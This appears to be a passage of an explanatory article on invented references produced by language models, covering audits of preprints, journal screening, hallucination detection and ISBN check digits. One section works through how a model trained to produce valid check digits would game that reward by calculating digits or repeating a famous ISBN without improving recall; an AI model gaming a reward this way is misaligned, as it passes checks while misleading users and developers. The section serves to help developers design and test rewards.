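Manuscripts that arXiv moderators reject contain more invented references than those they accept. Even so, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* estimates that 78.8% of invented references pass moderation, which isn't designed to check reference lists. The researchers also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references through to publication, and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published articles.

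Joe Shockman, the chief executive of Grounded AI, has a more favourable view of journals. He told Naddaf and Quill that his company's tool flags about ten times as many problematic references in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers catch a large share of them. Both findings could be true, because the preprint comparison includes only manuscripts that a journal eventually published and so omits any that editors rejected because of their references. However, Shockman's company sells the tool to publishers, and rejected manuscripts may have more faulty references for reasons unrelated to screening.

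Screening still takes a lot of human work. The company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references in submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and flagged 9,000 for people to check. Checking them at five minutes each would take 750 hours. In an interview by 林 (2026), *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*, Sabine Kleinert, a deputy editor of *The Lancet*, says that current tools help but cannot always detect realistic fakes.

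Editors also have to decide how to respond to a flagged reference. *The Lancet* rejects manuscripts with inappropriate invented references, even after initially accepting them. Springer Nature's head of research integrity told Naddaf and Quill that some authors had documented how a translation tool or similar software caused the error, and that the publisher corrects the paper in such cases. These cases are a reason to ask the author before assuming misconduct, as Schindler did with the Wikipedia editors who had added bad ISBNs.

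### What happens when training rewards valid identifiers

A developer might want to use the check digit as a training signal, since checking it takes very little computation. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Suppose that a model recalls the ISBNs of 30% of the books in its training questions, that 1 in 10 of its guesses is valid, and that a fifth of its valid guesses match some issued number. The table shows its average score per question under three scoring rules, depending on what it does about the other 70% of the books.

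| What the model does when it can't recall | 1 point if valid | 1 point if issued | 1 point if correctly matched, −1 if wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guesses every digit | 0.37 | 0.31 | −0.40 |
| Guesses, then calculates the check digit | 1.00 | 0.44 | −0.40 |
| Gives a famous book's ISBN | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.40 |
| Declines | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Rewarding a model for ISBNs with valid check digits favours calculating the digit, which gives a perfect score without improving recall. The check digit would then no longer distinguish recalled ISBNs from guesses. Rewarding only ISBNs that have been issued is little better, because the model can give the same real ISBN every time.

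Only the last rule favours declining. The penalty is essential, as Kalai and colleagues argue about tests in general, because without it all four strategies would score 0.30. The rule requires a list of books with their correct ISBNs, including those of other editions, so it takes more work to set up than a checksum.

No one seems to have published results from a training run that rewards valid identifiers, so it is unclear how quickly a model would learn to calculate them. But language models can already reproduce the ISBN check-digit rule, so training would only have to make them apply it when someone asks for an ISBN.

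A developer can test whether a model has learned to calculate check digits by asking it for the ISBNs of invented books before and after training. If the share of valid answers rises from 10% to 60%, the model has probably learned to calculate them. If the model declines to answer more often and the share stays near 10%, the check remains useful. The developer should use the check digit only for evaluation and keep it out of the reward. Even then, repeatedly choosing the version of a model that gives the most valid ISBNs would gradually favour versions that calculate check digits.

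### Can failed checks teach a detector?

A developer could also use failed checks to train a separate program that detects invented statements. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a detector generally needs examples of false statements as well as true ones.

In their setting, K is the set of all true statements and G is the set of statements that the model can produce. The detector has a list of candidates for K but no indication of which one is right. It receives the members of K one at a time, and can check whether any particular statement belongs to G. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always correctly determines whether G lies entirely within K.

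DOIs show the difficulty most clearly because their suffixes can have any length, so the number of possible DOIs is unlimited. Suppose the model can write every well-formed DOI. If all of them have been issued, it never invents one, but if only a finite list has been issued, it can. A detector that is given only issued DOIs can never rule out that those it has received so far are the complete list. Someone who controls the order can supply new DOIs until the detector classifies the model as reliable, then repeat old ones until it reverses the classification, and can continue this cycle forever.

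Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, in which the candidates for K are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on. They mistakenly say that no detector can succeed there. The smallest member of each set identifies it, so a detector that always guesses the multiples of the smallest number it has seen will eventually be right. The general theorem doesn't depend on this example.

If the detector also receives false statements labelled as false, it can always succeed. It declares the model unreliable as soon as it finds that one of those statements belongs to G. This works because every false statement eventually appears with its label.

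Check digits make it easy to collect many examples of false identifiers for training a detector. But ISBNs that fail the check can't train it to recognize valid numbers that nobody has issued, or real numbers attached to the wrong book. Examples of those errors have to come from looking up the numbers and comparing titles. Without them, if a model calculated its check digits, it would never produce the kind of error the detector was trained on, and the detector would wrongly classify it as reliable.

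The labels would also be noisy. In the example with 10,000 ISBNs, 95 of the 545 failures, or 17%, belong to genuine references with typos. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether detection is still possible when some negative examples are wrong. Failed checks are probably most useful for choosing which references a person should label.

### Models that search

A model with web search can copy an ISBN from a catalogue page. If the check digit then fails, that suggests a copying error, which is the kind of error check digits were designed to catch. But a model can also get several digits wrong at once, for example by miscopying a three-digit token, and the resulting ISBN may still pass the check.

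The check can't detect a number that the model copied correctly from the wrong entry, as ChatGPT may have done when it gave a solvent's CAS number for ethanol. Comparing the registered name or title with the one in the answer therefore matters more for models that search.

A program can use saved search results to test whether the model copied a number. It removes hyphens and spaces, converts ten-digit ISBNs to thirteen digits, and looks for the model's number in the retrieved pages. A number that appears there is no evidence of recall. If the number differs by one digit from a number on the page, the model probably miscopied it. If nothing similar appears, the model recalled or guessed the number, and the check digit can be interpreted as it would be for a model without tools.

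People disagree about how much AI search has contributed to the rise in invented references. Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, attributes almost all of them to general-purpose chatbots that write references without looking anything up. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* suggests that AI search and research assistants may have contributed, because the steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release.

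Topaz attributes the same timing to the 100 to 200 days that biomedical papers usually take from submission to publication. That could explain the delay in PubMed Central, but not the similar one on arXiv, where preprints appear much sooner. Authors may also have taken time to trust chatbots with their references, but the audits can't settle this because they don't record which tool an author used.

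Lookups can also go wrong because invented works can enter the sources that a program consults. Google Scholar lists works that it knows only from other papers' references, and *LLM hallucinations in the wild* found a growing number of such entries that match no real publication. The audit accepted a title if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so it may have counted some widely copied invented works as real. Looking up a DOI with the agency that registered it is safer than accepting a title because other papers cite it.
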